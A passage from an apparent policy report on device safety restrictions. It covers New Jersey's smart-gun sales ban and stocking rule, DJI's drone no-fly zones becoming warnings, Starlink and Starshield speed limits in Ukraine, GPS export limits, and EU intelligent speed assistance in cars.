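The fear of failure is weaker for most household robots, because a robot that wrongly refuses to carry a box usually wastes only a few minutes. It is stronger for cars, because a driver may need to escape a fire or reach a hospital. Cost should matter less for both, because a restriction that adds a few hundred dollars raises the price of a car or an expensive robot by a smaller percentage than that of a $600 pistol.

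Of the objections to the 1974 seat-belt interlock, the loss of control applies most directly to other machines. Any car or robot that assesses its owner's conduct treats that owner as the interlock treated the unbelted driver, and drivers who switch off speed warnings are reacting in much the same way. Designers can avoid the interlock's mistakes by first testing a restriction in ordinary use and by not refusing people who are about to comply.

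Worries about reporting should be greater for a robot than for a gun. A pistol can work without a radio, but a household robot needs cameras or other sensors to navigate, and its maker will probably want to update its software over the internet. The maker can process images inside the robot and let outsiders check what data leaves it. Ruling out remote shut-off is harder while the robot stays connected.

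Car buyers are more used to mandates than robot owners are, because they have lived with compulsory safety equipment for decades. But robot owners have so far formed few habits that a refusal would disrupt, whereas nearly nine in ten Americans didn't wear seat belts when the interlock arrived. Carelessness could also carry over from cars to robots, if parents leave a small child alone with a robot because they trust it to refuse dangerous orders.

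## New Jersey's smart-gun mandate and what it did

In December 2002 New Jersey passed a law to stop its gun dealers from selling ordinary handguns to the public once a smart gun became available anywhere in the United States. The ban never took effect, and in 2019 the state replaced it with a milder mandate that requires every dealer to stock one approved smart gun once a state commission approves a first model. Much of the gun industry, and eventually the law's sponsor, came to think the ban had held back the smart guns it was supposed to encourage.

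### The 2002 law

The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the sale of handguns* gives its purpose as "fostering the development of personalized handguns by firearms manufacturers". The state had already put $1 million into research. With competing guns banned, whoever built a smart gun first would in effect have a guaranteed market.

To count as personalised, a handgun needed a lock that was part of its original design, that nobody could readily deactivate, and that worked automatically "so that it may only be fired by an authorized or recognized user". The law did not require a particular technology, but listed radio tags, fingerprints and magnetic coding among the possibilities. The attorney general also had to find that the gun met the reliability standards its maker set for its ordinary handguns, or the industry's usual standards if the maker had none.

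The law counted smart guns as "available" once one manufacturer had delivered one production model to a licensed wholesale or retail dealer in New Jersey or any other state. A prototype didn't count, because a production model had to come from a regular process that produced multiple copies. Nobody had to buy the gun, and its price and the number the maker could supply didn't matter.

Once the ban began, the only handguns dealers could sell were listed smart guns and antiques, and a dealer who knowingly sold any other handgun would commit a crime. People could keep the handguns they already owned. The ban did not cover rifles and shotguns.

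Police officers, federal agents and members of the armed forces could still get ordinary handguns for official use, and competitors in certain shooting matches could get them too. State and local police could have lost their exemption later. A commission of six law-enforcement officials and a firearms instructor was to meet at least once a year to decide whether smart guns were good enough for police work, and if it decided they were, the attorney general could extend the ban to the police. Civilians had no such body. The police do have needs that a homeowner lacks, such as drawing from a holster, but a gun owner who doubted the locks could fairly ask why only the police got to decide when smart guns were ready.

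### How long the countdown would have lasted

News accounts differ on the delay between the first smart gun and the ban. MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide*, an NPR report from June 2014, gives 30 months, while WHYY's *A Jersey mystery* gives three years. Both fit the statute, because one of its steps could take up to six months. The table gives the dates for a hypothetical case in which the attorney general reports on 15 January 2015 that a smart gun is available.

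| Step | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney general orders the state police to list the permitted guns | 1 January 2017 | 1 January 2017 |
| Dealers receive the list | January 2017 | 1 July 2017 |
| The ban begins | 1 July 2017 | 1 January 2018 |

The wait is therefore between about 29 and 36 months. Kopel read the steps the same way in May 2014. The countdown started with the attorney general's report, which was due every six months, so a gun could be on sale for some time before then. The attorney general could also decide that the gun didn't qualify. Several accounts are less accurate about the starting point. The Trace dates it from when somebody offers a smart gun for sale, and WHYY from when smart guns are widely available.

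### The dealers who tried to sell the iP1

No dealer tested the law for more than a decade. In 2014, a shop in California and another in Maryland announced they would stock the Armatix iP1, the German .22 pistol that works with a wristwatch. Andy Raymond, co-owner of the Maryland shop, Engage Armament, said in a Facebook video that he hoped to reach people who had kept guns out of their homes because of their children.

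Both shops received many angry calls and messages, and Raymond said he received several death threats. Both shops soon dropped their plans. Neither was in New Jersey. Kopel told NPR that a seller had little reason to offer a smart gun if doing so would impose a handgun ban on another state.

The callers' fears then gained some support when a local chapter of the Brady Center, a gun-control group, sued New Jersey in May 2014. Courthouse News describes the suit as a demand for the attorney general's overdue reports, which the group said had stopped in 2003. According to *N.J. Attorney General Rejects Brady Campaign Bid to Trigger Handgun Ban* (2014), from the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, the group wanted a finding that the iP1 qualified, which would have started the countdown.

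### Why the attorney general rejected the gun

The acting attorney general, John Jay Hoffman, answered in November 2014 that no personalised handgun was available. The *Attorney General's Report to the Governor and the Legislature* (2014) accepts that a gun with a radio tag could qualify in principle. But the law required a gun that only an authorised or recognised user could fire, and anybody could fire the iP1 while it was within 10 inches of its watch (15 inches in other accounts). An attacker might grab the pistol while it was still close to the owner's wrist, or take the watch by force. The PIN and the timer did not prevent this, because they did not check who was pulling the trigger once the owner had enabled the pistol. Hoffman rejected the design on this ground without considering whether the iP1 was reliable.

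Hoffman was right about the weakness, but the same reasoning would exclude nearly every gun that uses a token, because a thief can steal the token. It is hard to see how any radio tag would have passed, although the law listed radio tags as acceptable. Read literally, the definition might exclude fingerprint guns too, since a reader that accepts one stranger in a million would still let an unauthorised person fire. The legislature had required the gun to block all unauthorised use, but only required it to be as reliable as ordinary guns.

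The ruling came about half a year too late to help the two dealers. Maryland's police laboratory had tested the iP1 in 2013. If New Jersey had kept up its reports and ruled on the design then, the dealers could have told their callers that selling it would not start the countdown. Some callers would still have been angry, since a later attorney general might have ruled differently on the next gun.

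### The 2019 replacement

State senator Loretta Weinberg, who sponsored the 2002 law with Richard Codey, conceded to NPR in 2014 that the mandate had become an obstacle to smart guns, "the exact opposite of what we really intended to do". She offered to repeal it if the NRA publicly agreed not to obstruct the technology, but said she got no reply.

The next year Weinberg proposed requiring each shop to carry one smart gun instead. Scott Bach, who led the NRA's state affiliate, opposed any requirement and said "take the mandates out", according to Biometric Update's *New Jersey Senator proposes revamp of smart gun law*. A version of Weinberg's plan became law on 16 July 2019.

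The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning personalized handguns* (2019) repealed the sales ban and created a seven-member Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission to set standards and keep a roster of approved guns. Within 60 days of the first listing, every licensed firearms dealer must have at least one listed model for sale and display it conspicuously. Dealers must take orders for any other listed gun and reorder within 21 days of selling their last listed gun. A first offence carries a fine of up to $500, a second up to $1,000, and a third a six-month suspension of the dealer's licence.

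An earlier draft would have let dealers apply for an exemption based on their size or sales, and automatically exempted shops that sell no handguns. Legislators removed both provisions, so even a shop that sells only hunting rifles would have to stock a smart pistol.

Each dealer must also post a sign describing the features that smart guns have and traditional guns lack. The NRA's lobbyists object to this in NRA-ILA (2023). They have a point, because the rule doesn't require the sign to mention the higher price or the risk of a wrongful refusal. Mark Oliva of the gun industry's trade association called the whole law an unworkable mandate in *N.J. Governor Signs Law to Require Firearm Retailers to Sell "Smart Guns"* (America's 1st Freedom).

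The new definition is easier to meet. A smart gun now has to be "reasonably resistant" to being fired by anyone except the owner or a person with the owner's consent. A token gun might pass this test even though someone who steals the token could fire it.

### The commission's nine criteria

The commission started slowly. The law took effect in February 2020 and gave the governor six months to appoint the public members, but his office announced appointments in April 2021 (New Jersey Governor's Office, *Governor Murphy Announces Appointments to Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission*, 2021). The first meeting with surviving minutes was in January 2022. The commission then had a year to set standards and took about 17 months.

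On 23 June 2023 it adopted the nine criteria in the Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission's *Performance Standards and Qualifying Criteria Resolution* (2023). To join the roster, a handgun must meet all of them:

1. It is reasonably resistant to being fired by anyone but an authorised user.
2. The technology is a permanent, irremovable part of the gun and of any device the user needs to fire it.
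3. Nobody can readily deactivate the technology.
4. The gun doesn't go off when someone abuses or mishandles it.
5. Firing doesn't deform it or make it deteriorate.
6. Its design complies with state and federal law.
7. The gun and its packaging carry no deceptive statements.
8. Its maker holds the necessary licences.
9. The maker or an authorised distributor or dealer submits the gun, or consents to someone else submitting it.

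None of the nine criteria limits how often the gun may refuse its owner. The 2019 law required the commission to apply the reliability standards generally used in the industry, but the only one it found was a voluntary standard on rough handling, which concerns whether a gun goes off by accident. A pistol that refused its owner one time in five could meet the criteria as written, unless the commission's test methods ruled it out. The federal specifications for police pistols have the opposite gap, with no limit on how often a stranger may get past the lock. The first of the nine criteria sets no such limit either.

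Margot Hirsch, who led a foundation that supports smart-gun inventors, told The Trace that the commission was setting technical standards without real experts. The law reserves one of the commission's seven seats for a specialist in radio tags or biometrics, and The Trace reported that the inventor of a biometric gun lock was a member. But the specialist's seat may have been empty on the day of the vote. The Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission's *Public Session Meeting Minutes* (2023) list only six members, and the following month's announcement of the criteria mentions no technical specialist. The meeting lasted 44 minutes, and nobody from the public attended.

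That announcement, the New Jersey Attorney General's *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized 'smart' handguns* (2023), promised test methods and an application process next. The commission does not appear to have got much further. In April 2025 Kloepfer, Biofire's chief executive, still said the stocking rule would take effect when a gun was certified. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's survey of July 2026 covers all three smart guns on sale and mentions no approval by New Jersey. The board describes New Jersey's mandates as repealed, which is true of the sales ban but not of the stocking rule. *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, a guide to the law from the gun-control group Giffords, still says a first approval would trigger the rule.

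### Why Biofire will not apply

Biofire's pistol is the obvious candidate for the roster, but Kloepfer has ruled out submitting it. He told the Massachusetts commission on firearm technology that the stocking rule would be "an undue burden on retailers" and would encourage people to use his product as a political weapon. Biofire wants gun shops to recommend its pistol, and he thinks they are less likely to recommend a gun the state forces them to carry.

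Being on the roster would also bring Biofire little revenue. New Jersey has more than 300 gun shops, and if each bought one pistol at the lowest retail price of $1,499, sales would total about $450,000. Biofire has raised more than $50 million from investors and had thousands of pre-orders by 2025. It also doesn't need to be on the roster to sell the pistol, which Kloepfer says is already approved for sale in all fifty states.

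The 2019 law lets a "manufacturer or other entity" apply, and in 2023 The Trace asked whether New Jersey could list a gun against its maker's wishes. The ninth criterion largely resolves this. Biofire sells only through its own website, so no outside dealer could apply in its place. The Sentry's maker sells through partner dealers, and one of them could in theory submit that pistol and start the 60-day period for every shop in the state.

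### Did the mandate freeze the technology?

Kloepfer says the 2002 law "froze" the field by antagonising gun owners and scaring off investors. He raised money for a smart gun while the ban was still law, which gives his view some weight. He also notes that a mandate could give his company a monopoly, so he appears to be arguing against his financial interest, although his customers are gun owners who would resent a company that helped impose a mandate. Hirsch's foundation, which doesn't sell guns, agrees that the law has been an obstacle.

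The best evidence of the law's effect is from 2014, when two shops wanted to sell a finished gun, the Armatix iP1, and gave up because of threats linked to the law. Armatix said it was interested in selling a 9mm successor in 2016, when the law was still in force, and the Maryland board believes the company never sold either pistol in the United States. But the iP1 was not much of a loss, since The Trace calls it an "unmitigated failure" because magnets could disable its lock.

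The case that the mandate held back smart guns is much weaker for the years before 2014. Colt stopped work on its pistol in 2000, two years before the law. iGun shelved its shotgun after market research found few buyers, and selling a shotgun could not have triggered a ban on handguns. Smith & Wesson and FN never got their prototypes ready for sale. All of these failures can be explained without the New Jersey law. The law might have discouraged other investors from continuing the companies' work, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of their poor results.

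Hostility to smart guns also predates the law's effects. Gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson in 2000 over an agreement that included a promise to adopt the technology. Steve Morton, a Connecticut entrepreneur, told WHYY that he was ridiculed and harassed while trying to develop a smart gun. He gave up more than a decade before the interview, which took place after the 2012 Newtown school shooting, so he probably quit around the time the law passed or earlier.

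Researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology expected gunmakers to adopt their grip sensor, but none did. Donald Sebastian, who oversaw the work, blamed the political fight, in which one side saw a plot to make guns unreliable and the other perhaps hoped for gun control by stealth. He told NPR in 2014 that the remaining engineering could take two years. Twelve years later, none of the three smart guns on sale uses that sensor, so the technical problems may have been harder than they seemed in the laboratory.

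The Maryland Handgun Roster Board thinks the timing supports Biofire, because the board had almost nothing to put in its annual reports for years and then activity picked up at a point "roughly corresponding" to the repeal. But the dates match only loosely, since Kloepfer began working on the technology around 2012 and founded Biofire in 2016, three years before the repeal. Fingerprint and face sensors also became common in phones during the 2010s, which would have helped a smart-gun company whatever New Jersey did. The newer guns also reached the market while the stocking rule was law.

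The board knows of no large gunmaker that has announced plans for a smart gun, even though the ban is gone, and says Colt, Remington and FN appear to have abandoned their earlier work. This suggests the ban may not have been the main obstacle. Large gunmakers may still be wary of the stocking rule or of another boycott. Kloepfer also points to cost, since Biofire spent tens of millions of dollars on a single model.

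Supporters of the law have offered a different account. Weinberg told The Trace in 2023 that the ban was a response to the industry's resistance and compared it to laws requiring seat belts and airbags. Bryan Miller, who campaigned for the 2002 law, regretted the compromise that gave gunmakers a grace period of about three years, and told WHYY that the companies knew very well how to make smart guns but refused to. The federal prototypes don't support his claim. Weinberg has also denied that the 2019 version discourages anybody, since it doesn't prevent research and development. The law doesn't prevent either, but a company may hesitate to fund research if it expects opposition when it starts selling.

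On this evidence, the mandate probably delayed smart guns once one was ready to sell. For most of the decade before that, it could not have kept any off the market because makers had none ready.

### The trouble with a first-sale trigger

Under the 2002 law, one seller's decision to offer a smart gun would start the countdown to a statewide ban. Suppose a shop expects to sell 50 smart guns at a profit of $150 each, or $7,500 in all. Gun owners in New Jersey stand to lose access to thousands of models, so they and their allies will work much harder to stop the sale than the shop will to make it. They also need to scare off only the first seller, because threatening a second would not stop the countdown. Every company therefore does better by waiting for a rival to go first and take the abuse.

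Unlike New Jersey's mandate, seat-belt rules took effect on a date set by regulators, and every carmaker had to comply whether or not a competitor had moved first. The European Union did the same with engine immobilisers in 1998, and Congress has ordered a common rule on impaired-driving technology for new cars. When the date is fixed, opponents cannot block a mandate by threatening the first seller. But legislators have to know that the technology will be ready, and in 2002 they did not know that about smart guns. A law could instead wait until several makers had sold guns that passed a published reliability test, so that no single launch would trigger the mandate.

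The 2019 rule has a milder form of the same fault. It requires little of dealers compared with a ban, but the first maker to win approval still triggers a duty for more than 300 shops, which the maker needs as partners.

### Stocking rules, police purchases and subsidies

Legislators who want more smart guns in use have other tools besides a sales ban.

| Policy | What sets it off | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
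|---|---|---|---|
| Sales ban (2002) | The first delivery in any state, once the attorney general reports it | Anyone who wants an ordinary handgun from a New Jersey dealer | Opponents can target the first seller |
| Stocking rule (2019) | The first approval | Dealers | Makers can decline to apply |
| Police purchasing | A police force's own decision | Taxpayers, and officers if the lock fails | A good police pistol may not suit a home |
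| Subsidy | A buyer's choice | Taxpayers | It may pay people who would have bought anyway |

A stocking rule lets customers handle smart guns in shops, and most gun owners in the 2019 Johns Hopkins survey were happy for shops to sell them. But the rule can't make anyone buy one, and a shop that stocks a single smart pistol complies fully even if the pistol never sells.

Police purchasing addresses the worry about failure most directly, because police forces have firearms instructors and ranges and could record every refusal. Sebastian argued that use by police and soldiers was the way to "break the logjam". No agency had signed up when NPR reported in 2014. In 2026 the Maryland board knew of one, the Texas sheriff's office that uses the Sentry to move prisoners. Results from police work would apply only partly to guns kept at home, because a duty pistol gets regular maintenance and may need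 to fail differently from a bedside one. Kloepfer suggests that states have their own firearms experts evaluate smart guns independently, and those evaluations could include the models meant for homes.

He would also like tax credits or rebates for buyers. The Massachusetts commission he addressed, the Special Legislative Commission on Emerging Firearm Technology, met seven times between January and July 2025 and voted on its report at the last meeting. It backed sales-tax exemptions for smart guns, according to Citizen Portal's *Commission endorses sales-tax incentives for personalized firearms; two exemption options pass* (2025), an AI-written summary of the meeting. At the state's 6.25% rate, an exemption would save the buyer of a $1,499 pistol about $94. The pistol would still cost roughly $800 more than an average gun, and only 19% of owners in the Johns Hopkins survey were likely to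 buy even at a $300 premium.

A larger subsidy would attract more buyers, including some who would otherwise have no gun at home. Most of the money could also go to careful owners who already use a safe, since they are the most likely customers. A state could get more for its money by paying only when a household with children trades in an ordinary pistol, because the smart gun would then replace a gun that a child might have fired.

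## Limits on where drones and other devices may operate

In 2013, DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, began restricting the use of its drones based on their location, though no law required it to. In January 2025, it finished replacing the strictest form of this restriction with a warning that pilots can dismiss.

### How a geofence works

A drone with a geofence, or stored boundary, works out its position from satellite signals such as GPS and compares it with a map of closed zones. The zones are usually circles or polygons, according to *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021). For a circle, the software checks whether the drone's distance from the centre is less than the radius. For a polygon, it can draw an imaginary line outwards from the drone and count the edges the line crosses, with an odd number meaning that the drone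 is inside.

A rule then determines whether the drone shows a warning, refuses to take off, stops at the boundary or lands. Refusing to take off is nearly always safe, but a forced landing may not be if the drone is over a motorway.

A drone's position reading and its map of restricted areas can both fail. The Robot Report records that DJI said in 2015 its limits would hold as long as the drone was receiving satellite signals, so the limits don't apply to a drone without a signal. A design that prevented flight without a signal would ground drones indoors and under bridges, where signals are weak. The map also goes out of date, because a drone receives temporary closures, such as one over a wildfire, only if its owner connects it to the internet.

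Even a drone's exact position doesn't show why it is there. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recorded two drones inside a temporary no-fly zone for a VIP visit to Indianapolis in July 2024. One had a clear view of the protected site and the other a poor one. The researchers had position, height and speed data for both drones but couldn't be sure of their purpose. They suspected that the first was a police drone because its view was so good, but an attacker would want the same view.

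### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI's first no-fly zones covered airports. In January 2015, a drunken, off-duty government employee crashed a DJI drone in the White House grounds. The company then announced an update that would stop its drones from flying within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington. The update would also block flights near more than 10,000 airports, though most owners could decline to install it (Kedmey, 2015).

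In the most sensitive zones, DJI's app showed a warning and the drone would not fly. Pilots with permission to fly there had to email DJI, according to DroneLife (2016). Pilots could quickly unlock some other zones themselves through an account tied to a credit card or mobile phone number, and DJI said investigators might obtain those details after an incident.

The early airport zones were circles, which closed the land beside a runway as well as the approaches at each end. According to Sensors and Systems, DJI later switched to three-dimensional "bow tie" shapes based on the risk to arriving and departing aircraft. A zone that matches the risk more closely blocks fewer safe flights without letting more drones into dangerous areas.

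Unlocking the strictest zones remained slow. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, told Hollister in *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying* that about half of the urban area in the United States lies in controlled airspace, where drone pilots need FAA permission. An automated FAA system called LAANC could grant that permission at once, but the pilot might then have to apply to DJI, where a person read every request. DJI tried to answer within an hour, but a roof surveyor with a fixed time slot could lose the job while waiting.

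Police and fire crews also encountered the blocks, sometimes daily or weekly, according to Wayne Baker, who handles public safety at DJI. The company had a programme for approved agencies, but it could still fail when a pilot travelled to help a neighbouring agency or used a different login. Baker gave the example of an autistic child missing in bad weather. Serious harm from a delay is plausible, but neither he nor Welsh could point to a death or injury that one had caused.

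DJI's map also differed from the law. DJI says it based its airport zones on an international standard that did not always match FAA data, which left pilots unsure where they could fly.

### Why DJI turned the blocks into warnings

DJI began replacing the blocks with warnings in January 2024 in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June. According to DJI, the remaining EU countries and the United States followed in January 2025, and the US change began on January 13. The app now shows official FAA zones and warns pilots, but it no longer stops the drone from flying in them.

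DJI mainly argues that aviation law makes the pilot responsible for where an aircraft goes. No regulator had required geofencing in the decade since the company introduced it. The FAA had instead chosen training, LAANC and Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a number plate. Welsh added that geofencing "was never going to stop a bad actor", who could wrap the GPS receiver in tin foil. He said saving money was not the focus, although the work of reviewing requests had been growing "exponentially".

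heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* raised the possibility that the company was reacting to US restrictions on its products. DJI denies that politics played any part, and the earlier European rollout supports the denial.

Hollister asked Welsh whether regulators had seen no need to mandate geofencing because most drones already had DJI's. Welsh replied that a rule can't sensibly depend on one manufacturer, since a French or American drone over an airport is just as dangerous. That is a good reason to require geofencing on all drones, but it does little to justify removing the block from the most common ones.

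The tin-foil argument also doesn't apply to careless beginners, the people the geofence was best at stopping, because they don't wrap their drones in foil. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* quotes Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, as saying there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He also said the change mattered most for pilots who know little about airspace.

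Critics also doubt that Remote ID can replace geofencing. Drones under 250 grams don't have to broadcast it, and Commercial UAV News expects low compliance among older models. ASSURE's receivers picked up the signals only at limited range. Even if Remote ID worked perfectly, it would help police find a pilot after the flight had begun, whereas geofencing prevents the drone from taking off.

Days before DJI removed its flight blocks in the US, a DJI drone under 250 grams damaged the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The blocks were still in force, so the incident doesn't show the effect of removing them. DJI's only restriction over the fires was a zone that pilots could unlock themselves. The pilot may have unlocked it or never downloaded it.

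### What happened to incursions

No published study seems to isolate the effect of the change by comparing flights before and after it. DJI says there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe, but gives no figures.

The blocks didn't keep every drone away from airports. ASSURE tracked flights between November 2023 and November 2024, when the blocks still applied in the United States. Near Terre Haute airport in Indiana, it could match only 121 of 376 flights (32%) to a LAANC approval. At Daytona Beach, in Florida, it matched 179 of 335 (53%). Some of the unmatched flights probably had a different kind of FAA permission, so these figures don't show how many flights were illegal. One drone flew over a federal prison.

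According to AOPA, a US pilots' association, an earlier study at Daytona Beach found signs that DJI's geofence had stopped two drones within a nautical mile of the airport, but other drones flew there and the researchers couldn't tell how. Fox News reports that drones were involved in 122 of 240 reported near misses at the 30 busiest US airports over a decade. The geofence existed for most of that time, but the total doesn't show how many more near misses there would have been without it.

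ASSURE predicts that removing the blocks will probably increase incursions. Drone Industry Review (2025) reports that US incursions rose 26% that year and treats DJI's decision as one of several possible causes. More drones in the air or better detection could also raise the count.

DJI does not appear to have restored the blocks by late 2026. The undated Robotics Press article *DJI Drones Operate Over U.S. Military Bases* describes the city of El Paso flying DJI drones next to the army's Fort Bliss. It also reports a retired colonel's complaint that removing the blocks opened sensitive sites to such drones. A block might not have stopped El Paso, since a city could have applied for an unlock.

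### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by the US company SpaceX. By January 2026, Russian forces were fitting smuggled Starlink terminals to attack drones, which let distant operators watch live video and steer. *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use* (Lapaiev, 2026) describes evidence that such drones hit a passenger train on 27 January, killing six people, and a miners' bus on 1 February, killing 12.

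SpaceX first limited the speed at which terminals in Ukraine would work. Lapaiev gives the limit as 75 km/h and DroneXL (2026) as 75 to 90 km/h, while Meduza (2026) reports that terminals stopped working if they stayed above 90 km/h. The limit may have changed over those days. Speed was a convenient sign of hostile use because Russia's strike drones fly faster than most of the small drones Ukraine steers by video.

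Speed did not reliably distinguish drones from cars and trains. According to Adaptis, a technology vendor, Ukrainians travelling at speed lost their internet access on 30 January, and the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, apologised the next day.

The government and SpaceX then set up a register of approved terminals. From 3 February, businesses could apply online and private citizens at service centres, giving their terminal and account numbers, 112.ua reports. Military units used a separate secure channel, according to The Record, and registered brigades could have the speed limit lifted, according to DroneXL. Ukraine was using about 30,000 terminals, according to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, so registration was a large wartime job. Some Ukrainian users had temporary outages, according to Particle.news' *Ukraine, SpaceX Cut Off Illicit Russian Starlink Use Across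 Front*. It dates the loss of Russian connections to 5 and 6 February, but the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, dates the block to 1 February.

The register works like an identity lock, except that it checks the terminal rather than the person. It can let a Ukrainian drone fly fast while cutting off a Russian one beside it, which a speed limit can't do. A captured Ukrainian terminal would presumably keep working until somebody reported it.

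The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, estimates that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40% less effective. The Insider reports that Ukraine's general staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 a day from 2 to 8 February. A single day is an unreliable baseline, and other factors could have slowed the fighting. The foundation expects Russia to need three to five years to find an adequate replacement for Starlink, but Kolomychenko (2026) argues that Starlink can be replaced.

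### The limit on Ukraine's own drones

In October 2026 a similar restriction affected the Ukrainian army, whose fast drones use Starshield, SpaceX's military service. On 14 October a Ukrainian communications specialist said that terminals had stopped working above 100 mph (about 160 km/h). The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that the army had received no warning and had to abandon or change some missions. *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the limit lasted ten days but was back by 12 November.

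Starshield's speed limit depended on location. According to h.ua's *Обмеження Starshield ускладнюють перехоплення російських дронів поблизу фронту* (2026), defence ministry tests found the limit over Russian-occupied land but not over land Ukraine held, although soldiers also reported trouble near the front line. The limit hampered Ukrainian strikes behind the front, according to Myronyshena's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (2026).

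The Starshield limit also hampered Ukraine's defence. Ukraine sends fast interceptor drones against Russia's jet-powered attack drones, and the interceptors lose contact with their operators above the limit. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky blamed the limit for successful attacks on electrical substations. In October, however, Ukraine's interception rate for jet drones fell only from 77% to about 74%, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems*. Ukraine's prime minister expected up to 6,500 such drones in November. If the limit caused the whole three-point drop, it would let through nearly 200 more drones at that scale.

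Nobody has publicly accepted responsibility. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, said the use of Starshield was up to the US government, which made no public comment. Zelensky said SpaceX had denied that any restriction existed and blamed a technical fault. Musk had also accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms by using the civilian service for lethal attacks. Whether the limit stopped misuse depends on who defines misuse, because somebody in Washington may have wanted to prevent a strike that Ukraine considers lawful defence. Users who don't know who set a limit also can't ask that person for an exception.

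### Satellite-navigation receivers

Some civilian GPS receivers stop reporting their position above a set speed or altitude, usually 1,000 knots (about 1,900 km/h) or 60,000 feet (about 18,000 metres). These limits are meant to keep cheap receivers out of ballistic missiles.

Some GPS makers disable the receiver when it passes either the speed limit or the altitude limit, and others only when it passes both, according to Make's *GPS Units Disable Themselves If They Go Faster Than 1,200 MPH*. A research balloon drifting at 30,000 metres would lose its position under the "either" rule and keep it under the "both" rule. But the "both" rule would also let a receiver keep working on a missile that flies fast and low. One receiver that uses the "either" rule keeps resetting itself until it is back within the limits, according to Raveon's *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits*.

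Raveon says the limits are required on every receiver that a company may export, but Kim (2022), in *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment*, describes a narrower rule. Missile-technology controls cover civilian receivers designed for aircraft if they can navigate above 600 metres per second, or about 1,170 knots, while ordinary commercial receivers fall into a less strict category. A maker can therefore build in a limit to avoid the stricter controls. Satellite builders, who need more than the limits allow, have obtained unrestricted receivers by signing export paperwork. They plan launches long in advance, so the paperwork delay causes them few problems.

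### A gun that fires only at home

In 1984, the inventor John Martin proposed a gun that would defend a home but be useless for a robbery elsewhere. One version is the patented design that fires only after lying still. In another, a signal from a transmitter in the house enables the gun. A portable transmitter would have to stay still for perhaps 24 hours before it began sending, so a robber couldn't simply bring it along. Later patents use GPS or mobile-phone signals, which can be unreliable indoors. Nobody has brought such a gun to market.

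A location lock on a gun can stop some crimes that an identity lock permits, such as the owner shooting someone in the street. But it would permit much of what an identity lock is best at preventing, such as a teenager's suicide or a toddler's accident at home. Combining the locks would cover more misuse, but the gun wouldn't fire for its owner if either lock failed. The owner also couldn't hunt with it or carry it for protection unless someone had enabled it for those places in advance.

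### A rescue drone inside a closed zone

Suppose a wildfire traps people in a valley, and the authorities close the airspace so that firefighting planes can work. Rescue crews need to fly drones inside the closed zone to find the survivors. The law usually allows such flights. The Indianapolis closure, for example, exempted police, firefighting and air-ambulance flights on active missions and gave a telephone number for coordination, open from 7am to 11pm. A boundary on a map includes such exceptions only if somebody programs them in.

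Suppose also that 100 sightseers and ten rescue crews try to fly. The closure has reached all ten crews' drones but only 60 of the sightseers', because the other 40 haven't connected to the internet. A warning would turn back 45 of those 60 sightseers. Eight of the crews have arranged exemptions in advance. These figures are invented to show how the three designs differ.

| Design | Sightseers who fly | Rescue crews who have to wait |
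|---|---|---|
| Hard block | 40 | 10 |
| Warning | 55 | 0 |
| Hard block with pre-approved exemptions | 40 | 2 |

The hard block is worst for the crews because they keep their maps up to date. Welsh said that in the Los Angeles fires, a hard lock could have hampered firefighters while failing to stop onlookers. Exemptions remove most of that harm without letting in any more sightseers. Compared with a warning, they keep out 15 more sightseers but make two crews wait. That is worthwhile if the crews can get approval in a minute, but possibly terrible if it takes an hour. None of the three designs would stop someone who blocks the satellite signal.

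DJI's experience suggests that an exemption should belong to the agency rather than to one login or district, and that the official running the rescue should be able to add a crew on the spot. It is harder to decide who should hold that power, since anyone who has it could open a zone for the wrong person.

### When place is a good stand-in for misuse

A boundary works well if a device that crosses it is probably being misused, which is true only when few people have a legitimate reason to cross. Approving exceptions quickly keeps the harm low when those few are wrongly refused. The speed and altitude limits on satellite-navigation receivers meet both conditions, because hardly any civilian equipment travels that fast and that high, and its builders can apply for an exception months ahead.

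A hard block suits places where few people have a legitimate reason to go and those who do can get an exemption. A prison or the White House could meet both conditions if the police had standing exemptions. Half of a country's urban airspace does not, because most people who want to fly there have harmless purposes, such as surveying roofs. Speed limits in cars face a similar difficulty, since nearly every driver on a road has a right to be there. The Starshield limit met neither condition for Ukraine, whose interceptor pilots had urgent reasons to cross the boundary and nobody they could ask to lift it.

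## Speed limiters and impairment detection in cars

The European Union has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in every new car sold there since July 2024. ISA works out the speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or cuts the engine's power. The driver can override it or switch it off. Several US states have chosen a stricter device for people with a record of extreme speeding. Congress has ordered regulators to require new cars to detect drunk drivers, but the regulators have not yet written the rule.

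### How ISA finds the limit and resists the driver

An ISA system finds the speed limit by reading road signs with a camera, looking up the road on a digital map, or both. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the system to find the new limit within two seconds of passing a sign. The system doesn't have to account for limits that change with the weather, the time of day or a trailer, and can assume the most common case.

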